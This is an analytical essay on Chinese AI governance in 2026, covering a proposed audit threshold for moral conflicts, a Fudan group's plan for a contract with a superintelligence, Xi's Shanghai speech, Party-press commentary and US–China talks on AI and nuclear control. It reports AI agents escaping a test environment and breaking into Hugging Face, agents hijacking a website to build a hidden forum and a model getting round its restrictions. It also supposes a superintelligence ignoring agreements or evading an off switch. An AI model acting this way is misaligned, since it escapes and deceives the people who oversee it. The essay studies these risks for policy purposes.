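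5. **Revision.** The ruling becomes a new rule. For example, the committee might allow entry when a life is in immediate danger but forbid any recording that the rescue doesn't need.

The new rule may help the next person, but the person on the floor could die while the committee meets. Suspending the decision also favours privacy, because a robot that waits outside is obeying the privacy rule. For emergencies, people would have to choose a default in advance, and four-valued logic can't determine which one.

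The second stage has a different weakness, which is that harmless text can trigger an audit. The appendix includes a short program that measures "moral friction" by how much less probable a text is under the robot's model than under the reference model. For each word or part of a word, the program subtracts the logarithm of the robot's model's probability from the logarithm of the reference model's, then adds up the differences. A total above the sample threshold of 0.5 triggers an audit. If the reference model gave a word a probability of 50% and the robot's model gave it 25%, the difference would be about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so that word alone could trigger one. Even if the difference averaged only 0.01 per word, a harmless conversation would cross the threshold after about 50 words.

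Developers could fix this with a higher threshold or an average. A harder problem is that the program measures surprise, not moral conflict. A recipe in an unfamiliar dialect might trigger it, while the dilemma might be entirely predictable to a robot trained on thousands of rescue stories. The method also needs a well-calibrated reference model, which for a superintelligence might mean a second system of similar ability that people already trust.

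The group aims to catch more than 90% of conflicts and to have the committee understand and decide more than 95% of the cases it receives. If a system only just met both targets, about one in seven conflicts would not get a proper decision. That failure rate could be acceptable for a hospital booking system, but not where one mistake might be irreversible. Evaluators would also struggle to measure the share of conflicts caught, because they would need to know how many the system had missed.

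### Could people hold a superintelligence to a contract?

For harder disputes, Yang's group proposes an "Ethicist AI" to interpret and supervise the contract. It would start by mapping human moral judgements. If people from many cultures gave similar ratings to theft, their answers would form one cluster, but answers about abortion might form two. The system would not force the two groups to agree, and the contract would leave room for both views.

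When two legitimate claims conflict, the Ethicist AI would look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no party can improve for itself by changing only its own choice. In the group's example, a dispute over whether to save younger patients first, the solution might favour the young in 80% of cases and the elderly in 20%, with some compensation. The group doesn't derive these numbers. A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in an arms race where neither side gains by disarming alone. It also depends on what each party can do, so an equilibrium between people and a much stronger superintelligence could be very unfair to people.

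The Ethicist AI would also test the contract against extreme scenarios and, if the contract failed, call all the parties together to revise it. The parties would include people with AI-enhanced minds, technical guardians of the contract, people who refuse enhancement and live in "ecological reserves", and the superintelligence itself. A reserve resident's vote would have the same weight as the superintelligence's. The group argues that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which depends on force, and people would have far less force than a superintelligence.

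This is a good reason to think that commands would fail, but it also applies to contracts. Suppose the superintelligence loses a vote on how much electricity it may use. If it can take the electricity anyway, an equal vote gives it no reason to accept the result. In Hobbes's theory, a ruler with overwhelming power makes people keep their agreements. Here the strongest party would be one of those making the agreement, and nobody could punish it for breaking it.

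A superintelligence might still keep the contract because it valued keeping promises, but developers would then already have solved much of the alignment problem. It might instead keep the contract because it needed something only people could provide, which would protect people only while the need lasted. Several superintelligences might also enforce the contract against one another, but they could equally agree to ignore it.

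Equal votes also make it hard to decide how to count voters. A superintelligence that can copy itself could outvote humanity if every copy had a vote. If all the copies shared one vote, someone would have to decide which systems counted as copies. The plan conflicts with the group's promise that people will have the final say. The committee that rules on individual cases has only human members, but the superintelligence would vote on the contract that governs the committee.

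Yang's group recognises part of the difficulty, writing that people might sign a contract with a superintelligence and then find every line "open to reinterpretation". It answers that a contract is valuable because the parties can revise it. CGAIG's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026), on a forerunner released in April, likewise describes an agreement that all sides can always renegotiate as equals. Revision helps when the parties have misunderstood each other or circumstances have changed, but not when one side can break the agreement without consequences, and a superintelligence might demand better terms each time.

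### Marxist language and classical texts

The Fudan report describes superintelligence in Marxist terms, as becoming a new "subject" that restructures the productive forces and the relations of production. In Marx's theory, machines are among the means of production, and the relations of production concern who owns and controls those means. A machine that became a subject would not fit easily into this scheme, because its aims could differ from both its owner's and the workers'. The report doesn't develop this point. It criticizes the control of AI by a few technology companies while billions of people supply data and have no voice, but that criticism would also apply to an ordinary tool.

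The report's case for a contract rests mainly on European and American philosophers, although one of its advisers specialises in Confucian ethics. It uses Chinese classics to explain when people should act. In the *Zhouyi*, or *Book of Changes*, frost underfoot is a sign that solid ice is coming. In the *Han Feizi*, a political work of the third century BC, the physician Bian Que warns Duke Huan of Cai about a disease in his skin. The duke feels well and ignores him. Bian Que repeats the warning when the disease has reached the muscles and again when it has reached the stomach. When it reaches the marrow, he flees, because nothing can save the duke.

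Han Fei tells this story in a chapter that illustrates sayings from the Daoist classic *Laozi*, so it is the closest the report comes to a Daoist argument. The story applies to superintelligence because the patient felt healthy while treatment was still possible, and a developer whose model passes every test may likewise see no reason to stop.

Yang's group matches the stages of the disease to stages of AI risk. It assigns ethical guidelines to the skin, mandatory regulation to the muscles, stricter institutional controls to the stomach, and law to the marrow. But in the story nobody can treat the disease once it reaches the marrow, and a law passed after people had lost control of a superintelligence would be just as useless. If the comparison holds, binding law should come at the first stage, before there are symptoms.

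## What the leadership and the Party press said in 2026

In China, only the Party and the state can make limits on superintelligence binding. During 2026, both began to speak more openly about the risk of losing control of AI. In January, *People's Daily* printed a warning about superintelligence by the scientist Zeng Yi, presented as his own opinion. Xi Jinping gave a speech on 17 July, and later articles in the Party press borrowed much of its wording. In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning about human survival that cited no scientist.

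### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), lists four questions he put to the audience. He began with "How to get along with thinking machines?" He then asked how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to ethical challenges, and how everyone can benefit from AI when the divide between countries keeps widening.

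Like Eddie Wu of Alibaba the year before, he assumed that machines that think would arrive and asked how people would live alongside them, but he did not ask whether anyone should build them.

The second of the four points in Xi's answer was about risk. He said countries should take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously and set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He said they should prevent misuse and make sure that AI is "always under human control". He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.

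Rebecca Arcesati found the phrase "loss of control" (失控) in the speech, but it does not appear in the ministry's English summary. Someone who read only the summary would see the familiar demand for human control and miss this new part.

Xi's demands for human control and for restraint in invoking national security can conflict. Suppose the United States proposed limiting the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and enforcing the limit through chip export controls. Xi's demand for human control would give China a reason to accept, but his objection to overstretching national security would give it a reason to refuse, since Beijing regards American chip controls as a prime example of such overstretching. In the summary, Xi does not say which demand comes first.

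Most of the speech was about development and access. Xi encouraged open-source AI and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with six regional groups and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He announced no equally specific measures on loss of control, such as a test, a laboratory or a deadline.

### How specialists read the speech

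According to Arcesati's entry in DigiChina's forum, Xi had already warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. In July he publicly applied the warning to AI. Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way that international safety researchers do. She sees the distinction between "inherent" (内生) and "secondary" (衍生) risks as one possible sign that they might, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design.

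Other official uses of these terms make the sign harder to interpret. Two days before the speech, the state news agency Xinhua used the same pair of terms in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026), a survey of global AI governance. Its examples of inherent risks were models that invent facts and models whose reasoning nobody can follow, and its examples of secondary risks were outdated laws and deliberate misuse. None of these involves a system that resists its overseers. But in November, Fang Binxing used the same Chinese word for "secondary" (translated earlier as "derived") to describe the risk of agents acting against people's wishes. An official who repeats Xi's phrase could therefore be worried about chatbots that make things up, or about agents that escape.

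Some official commentary on Xi's questions was about everyday life. In *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI Thinks for Us", 2026), published in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* on 24 July, the reporter Wang Meihua took up his question about ethics and governance. Wang discussed students who hand in homework clearly written by AI, and compared thinking to a muscle that weakens without use.

Arcesati found a similar concern in an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay's idea of human control included preserving human judgement and power. This is close to Fan Yaolin's idea of cognitive autonomy but very different from the argument about superintelligence and extinction. The two worries are still connected, because people who have stopped thinking for themselves would be poor overseers of a very capable AI.

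Xiaomeng Lu focused more on where the passage on risk appeared. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks on AI, or mention it briefly among other governance topics. In July Xi featured it prominently, and had discussed it at some length at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. Lu calls this a subtle but meaningful shift, but notes that China still requires little of the developers of the underlying models.

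Kendra Schaefer of the research consultancy Trivium China made the most specific forecast. She expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. She also noted that Xi had reaffirmed open source despite the growing risks, and attributed this to the chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

At the smaller sessions that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended, speakers discussed how to govern AI agents, including whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. An identity number would help investigators find out whose robot caused an accident, but it would be little use against software that can copy itself.

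### Blaming America for a real risk

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A week after Xi's speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the incident by Zhong Yan (钟言), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Goes Out of Control?", 2026). It begins by saying that what people had long feared had finally happened.

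Zhong accepts much of the basic argument for worrying about AI, and retells Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without any malice, turns the whole Earth into them. Zhong adds that even if everything an AI says is safe, the overall result may not be, because hundreds or thousands of small operations can add up to something its designers never imagined.

The commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely. It also gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong does not answer LeCun, but concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

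Zhong faults the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation, and the United States for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety. Zhong presents the escape as an example of what the American approach leads to. Zhong asks leading companies to develop AI prudently and install guardrails, but opposes refusing to develop or use it.

The incident is poor support for this comparison, because China's rules on generative AI would not have covered an unreleased system, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around its restrictions a month later.

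Chinese supporters of open models could draw a better argument from the same incident. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, to analyse the break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Open models can clearly help defenders, although attackers can download them too.

### The "Cold War" reply to Anthropic

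In his September essay, Dario Amodei called for an AI slowdown and tighter chip controls on China (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). *Global Times* focused on the chip controls. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true purpose was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

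In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Global Times' own reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted Amodei's hope that the measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told them the argument was contradictory because Amodei wanted to hold China back while admitting that a worldwide slowdown would need Chinese cooperation.

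The two aims are not strictly contradictory, since a government can try to strengthen its position before it negotiates. But Xiang was right that China has little reason to join a slowdown if the people proposing it also say they want China to fall further behind.

The editorial also claimed that excluding China from global innovation would markedly increase the risks of trial and error and of losing control, as quoted in Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. This could happen if laboratories did not share information about failures and so repeated them. But a developer with fewer chips would probably take longer to build a system capable of escaping. The newspaper did not deny that people could lose control of AI and, like Zhong Yan, argued that American policy was making this more likely.

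Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also replied on 14 September, saying that stoking fear, confrontation and cut-throat competition would harm global AI governance. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) points out that a Trump-Xi meeting was days away, with AI expected on the agenda.

State media were already attacking Anthropic before Amodei's essay. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised a policy paper in which the company advised Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. This supports Sheehan and Zhuang's view that the September attacks were mainly about how Amodei wrote about China. A proposal to slow down that did not include chip controls might have met a different response, though nobody tested this in September.

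### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published his own essay on AI. It came out in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine run by the CAC. Bloomberg found no sign that he had coordinated the timing, according to what appears to be a Ukrainian version of its story, *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). The financial site JRJ published a long extract, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), in which Chen lists six risks in this order:

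1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism.
2. **Cyberattack.** Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attacks are becoming cheap and automatic.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect data, and Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign products.
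4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries cite national security to restrict other countries' access to technology.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, nobody knows who is responsible for automated decisions, and the law lags behind.
6. **Warfare.** Militaries with better algorithms gain the initiative on the battlefield.

The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, notes that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction. It describes his top concern as social stability, but Chen lists political security first and wider effects on society fifth. Social stability is the broader term, since it would cover a bank run started by a false rumour, while Chen writes about threats to China's political system, institutions and ideology. Cowhig's summary of the ministry's concerns includes the threat that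 mass-produced, persuasive, human-sounding text poses to the Communist Party's leading position. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) concludes more broadly that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

None of the six headings is about losing control of AI. In five of them, the danger comes from people, organisations or foreign states that use AI for their own purposes. The fifth heading comes closest to the subject, since it covers systems that nobody can explain and decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, but Chen treats these as problems for law and regulation.

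The omission is weaker evidence of the leadership's views than it might seem, because Chen runs the ministry that deals with spies and subversion, and an official in that job would be expected to write about enemies. The ministry was also paying some attention to AI agents that misbehave. Four days after the essay, it publicised a case in which AI agents had hijacked a website and secretly set up an "underground forum", as China News Service reported in *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛”* (2026).

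China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. A system designed around his list would search the internet for forged videos and foreign hackers. It could catch a rogue agent that attacked a Chinese website, but it would be less likely to detect a dangerous model inside a Chinese laboratory, where there would be no hostile actor to look for.

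Chen repeats Xi's complaint about overstretching national security as the fourth risk, but the essay treats AI as a national security matter throughout. Beijing can respond that it objects only to security measures that restrict other countries' development. But Washington also describes its chip controls as self-protection, so this distinction does little to resolve the inconsistency.

### *Qiushi* on human survival

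The strongest warning of 2026 was *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), in *Qiushi*'s 22nd issue. The journal posted the issue online on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump. The article is signed Qingyuan (青原), which looks like a pen name. It has more authority than Zhong Yan's commentary because it ran in the journal itself, while the commentary appeared only on the website.

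The crucial sentence comes after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qingyuan calls what follows even more alarming and makes three claims:

- Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.
- During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect.
- Major risks that threaten human survival may even emerge.

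The first is a statement about the present, while the other two are possibilities. Together they follow the basic argument for worry quite closely. Qingyuan gives another part of that argument in an earlier paragraph, writing that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that it is hard to predict the limits of their abilities with traditional assessments. The article does not explain why an AI with the wrong goals would resist correction, or why people might notice too late.

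In June, *Qiushi*'s sister magazine *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿) had published a very different view. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), where the editors offered three scholars' views for readers' reference, Yang Jianlei wrote that panic about machines replacing people came from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang described AI as a tool without consciousness or values of its own. Yang and Qingyuan could both be right, because a tool without consciousness can still pursue the wrong goal.

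Qingyuan also differs from Zhong Yan on who is to blame when AI escapes. In July, Zhong treated an escaped AI as a result of American policy. In November, Qingyuan attributed the signs of escape to "frontier models" without naming a country or a company. The article accused "individual countries" of overstretching the concept of security and imposing export controls, but it blamed them for damaging trust and cooperation, not for AI that escapes.

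The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qingyuan wants better technology for detecting risks, "red lines" that nobody may cross, and AI that always stays under human control, but does not specify the red lines. Qingyuan also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and does not call for slower development.

Two of Qingyuan's recommendations fit the article's warning badly. Qingyuan wants each country to choose regulation suited to its own conditions, but the article has just argued that no single country can contain these risks. If a system that escaped in one country could threaten people everywhere, the weakest national rules would matter to everyone. Qingyuan also advises countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust from there. This is sensible when relations are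 bad, but it delays work on the gravest danger.

On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published three digests of the article, covering the challenges, the weaknesses of existing governance, and the remedies. The digest on the challenges repeats the sentence about human survival word for word. The editors chose to reprint the sentence after having 11 days to reconsider it, during which Xi and Trump met.

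### "Explosion" or "burst"?

jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) as a looser "intelligence burst". In ordinary Chinese, *baofa* can describe a volcano erupting or an industry suddenly booming. A "burst" of intelligence could just mean that many capable products arrive at about the same time, without the self-improvement that drives an intelligence explosion.

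The technical sense fits the context better, because repeated self-improvement might give an AI new goals and a boom in products alone would not. Qingyuan also mentions self-evolution in the same part of the article, and later describes AI as improving itself rapidly and autonomously. But Qingyuan never describes recursive self-improvement step by step, so the looser reading remains possible.

Both translations of the sentence include a threat to human survival, but they differ in how much time people would have. If AI improved gradually, governments could build trust through disaster relief and turn to harder subjects in a few years. In an intelligence explosion, they might not have that long, and Qingyuan's advice to start with the easy subjects would be dangerous.

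Readers may also disagree about whose view the sentence represents. Matt Sheehan emphasizes the journal's authority, but the article can also be read as *Qiushi*'s own opinion. Both readings are plausible. Editors at a Party journal probably wouldn't print such a sentence if they thought the leadership objected, but the leadership can tolerate a warning without planning to act on it.

### A change of policy or of vocabulary?

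The speeches and articles of 2026 did not change policy. They created no new duties or powers, such as a requirement that developers pass a test for dangerous capabilities or the authority for an agency to stop a training run.

The proposed remedies stayed nearly the same between 2025 and November 2026, even as the official description of the danger grew to include the end of humanity. Xi's list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response matched that of the 2025 Politburo study session, and both Zhong Yan and Qingyuan repeated it almost word for word.

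Even the language about survival had appeared before, in expert commentary on the CAC's website about the 2025 safety framework. The Party's main journal used it little more than a year later. The Party press was largely adopting a concern that its technical advisers had already written about.

That still matters inside the bureaucracy, because a regulator who wants to test models for dangerous capabilities can now quote Xi on loss of control and *Qiushi* on human survival. Opponents will find it harder to dismiss the idea as an American fashion. Schaefer's forecast of stricter testing before release depends on officials using the new language this way. The safety framework of September 2026, the first since Xi's speech, was still voluntary.

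Shared words may also lead foreign readers to see more agreement than there is. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Trump started using "super intelligence" in place of "AI" in September, and that China's foreign ministry said it respected the choice. A Chinese diplomat who uses the term with Americans may just be politely adopting Trump's name for existing AI, such as chatbots.

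Official language can also change long before the rules do. In Shanghai, Xi repeated the demand for permanent human control that the science ministry had made in its norms five years earlier. China still had no rule on how developers should prove that their systems met this demand.

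## Limits between states: weapons, nuclear command and talks with the United States

China made its firmest promise to another government about AI in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China has also asked for a ban on a very narrow class of weapons, proposed principles for all countries, and opened talks with the Trump administration. None of these steps restricts how capable an AI system may be.

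### The weapons China would ban

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats said they wanted a new protocol banning the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Countries could still develop and stockpile them. In a position paper that month, China gave such weapons five features:

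- They carry a large enough charge to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point during the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

If the definition requires all five features, the ban would cover almost no weapon that an army would want. Commanders have little use for a weapon that can't tell the enemy from their own troops, and any weapon that can be recalled would fall outside the definition. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, noted in a 2018 essay that China's air force published details of a drone-swarm contest on the same day that Chinese diplomats announced their support for a ban.

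In a 2022 working paper, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have much the same five features, from "acceptable" ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war. For example, China's test could allow a commander to launch 100 drones that choose their own targets for two hours, if the commander can call them back by radio. If the enemy jams the radio, the commander can no longer suspend the attack, and the acceptable weapon becomes much more like an unacceptable one. Jamming is also one of the main reasons armies want drones that work without a radio link.

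The fifth feature resembles the fear that an AI will improve itself beyond human understanding. But a superintelligent weapon would probably fall outside the definition, because it would choose targets too well to kill indiscriminately. It might also be built with an off switch and later find a way around it.

China has been more willing to endorse general principles on military AI than detailed ones. In a 2021 position paper, it asked countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. In 2023 it joined a call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague. But it abstained that December when 152 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. In September 2024, at a follow-up summit in Seoul, it declined to endorse a more detailed set of principles that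 about 60 countries supported.

### Human control in Chinese military writing

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is central to command as well as to weapons. Some doubt that people will be able to keep up. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing, described a battlefield "singularity" after which events would move too fast for the human brain and people would have to give most of their decision-making power to highly intelligent machines. Kania made the idea known abroad in her 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity*.

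A machine able to take over most of a commander's decisions would need many of the abilities of AGI, so Chen's argument bears on AGI even though it concerns only war. It also challenges China's diplomatic position. A commander with two seconds to review a plan that combines thousands of sensor readings can still press "stop" but has no good way to know when to do so. The weapon would pass China's test for acceptability even though people would have lost most of their control over the fighting.

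Other writers have been more cautious than Chen was in 2016. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that many Chinese defence experts doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. Some worried that AI could cause a crisis to escalate by accident. Officers have a practical reason to want AI under control, since an unreliable weapon can lose a battle. But this reason would weaken as the systems became more reliable, and it would be weakest for a system that performed perfectly in exercises but had different goals from its commander.

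### The 2024 nuclear statement

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In the White House's words, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Six months earlier, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made.

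In 2022 the three Western powers made a broader commitment, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima sentence covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. For example, an AI early-warning system might report 200 incoming missiles and recommend a response, leaving a president ten minutes to decide. If the president followed the recommendation, a person would have made the decision, as the statement requires, but almost everything the president knew about the attack would have come from the AI system.

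In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. Petrov could do this because he understood the system's weaknesses. An officer would find it harder to overrule an AI that had given correct warnings for years and whose reasoning he could not follow.

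This gap matters more if China shortens the time it allows for a decision. The Pentagon believes China is building an "early warning counterstrike" force, which could launch after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands.

The statement is also not a treaty. It has no inspections, doesn't define "control" or apply to conventional weapons, and didn't include Russia. Two years later, on the day Xi and Trump met in November 2026, they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

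Still, the sentence rules out one dangerous arrangement, a system that launches nuclear weapons with no person involved. It was probably easy to agree on, because neither leader had an obvious reason to want such a system. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether the two countries could agree to give up something they do want.

### What China has proposed to the world

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme. It calls for testing AI and managing it according to its level of risk, and for countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and forming "exclusive groups" or technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' development. These last objections were clearly aimed at the United States,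 which had tightened its controls on advanced chips the day before the announcement.

The initiative combines limits on what AI may do with limits on what the United States may do to China. A country could accept either set without the other, but presenting them together lets China describe a refusal to relax chip controls as a refusal to cooperate on AI safety.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition between countries could turn AI into a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate confidently without knowing that the brakes work. The comparison makes safety a condition for going fast, so someone who wants faster development can accept it. It also implies that developers should slow down if they doubt that AI is safe, but Ding did not propose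 a safety test or a limit on developing systems that fail one. He wanted the UN to lead on common rules.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Much of it is about spreading AI through computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation, shared data and help for developing countries. The safety section proposes assessing risks, testing, and exchanging information about threats. It is more practical than the 2023 initiative because two countries could exchange information without first agreeing on what to forbid. But it sets no capability threshold at which development should stop.

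Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote cooperation on innovation, widen access to AI, and coordinate national rules and standards. None of these purposes requires the power to inspect a laboratory or halt a training run. A year later, at the same Shanghai conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. An organisation made up mainly of such partners could help them obtain models and write rules for using them, but few of its members would develop frontier models. It could therefore do little about superintelligence unless the United States joined or made a separate agreement with China.

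### Talks with Washington in 2026

The Biden and Xi governments held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects specialists' reactions, which saw uncertain promise in the new channels. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive and credited the summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

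US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, and says they were part of economic and trade consultations. Having trade negotiators discuss AI gives the issue regular attention from senior officials. It also makes it easier for either side to exchange a safety measure for a tariff cut, or to suspend the talks during a dispute over chips.

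Xi then visited Washington. He told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Both governments published lists of results. The seventh item on the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things but called the first a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "SI", Trump's name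 for AI in general, though the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

The incident channel is the most concrete result. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compare it to the Cold War "red telephone" but that nobody has explained which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and began breaking into American hospitals' computer systems, American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. A quick call from Beijing could prevent retaliation and help the hospitals find and remove the agent. But the laboratory would first have to notice the escape and tell its own government, and Beijing would have to admit a failure that the United States might use against it. A rule requiring notification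 within a fixed number of hours would reduce the temptation to wait and see whether the problem went away.

The Chinese and American militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an autonomous Chinese drone rammed an American ship, officials might reasonably use either channel, so they would need to know in advance which one the other side was watching.

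### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices at the next summit for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was closer to the problem of superintelligence than anything in the September lists, because tests before release might reveal a dangerous ability while the developer could still contain it.

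Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Accounts of what they decided differ:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, 19 November | Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| BigGo Finance, 19 November | The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" |
| Bessent, 20 November | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

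BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which comes from a news aggregator, does not specify what the guardrails are. It reports Trump as saying that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned on the same day that regulation could hamper innovation. Agreeing to guardrails is consistent with that warning if the guardrails are slight enough, but the two leaders are unlikely to have agreed on a limit to superintelligence without defining it.

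Bessent made the military claim in a television interview after returning from China, quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but later said that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow an officer to order an invasion and then let drones choose every target. The first version would not allow this, but it requires only that humans be involved, which could mean a person watching a screen.

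The Chinese record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. Its one sentence on AI says that Xi called for human control, not that the two sides agreed on it, as it says they did on a plan for "strategic stability". The omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong, since such summaries leave out a great deal. His claim also fits what China has said about autonomous weapons. But an American official's televised account of a conversation doesn't commit China, and in a dispute Beijing could point to its own record and say that it had promised nothing about military operations.

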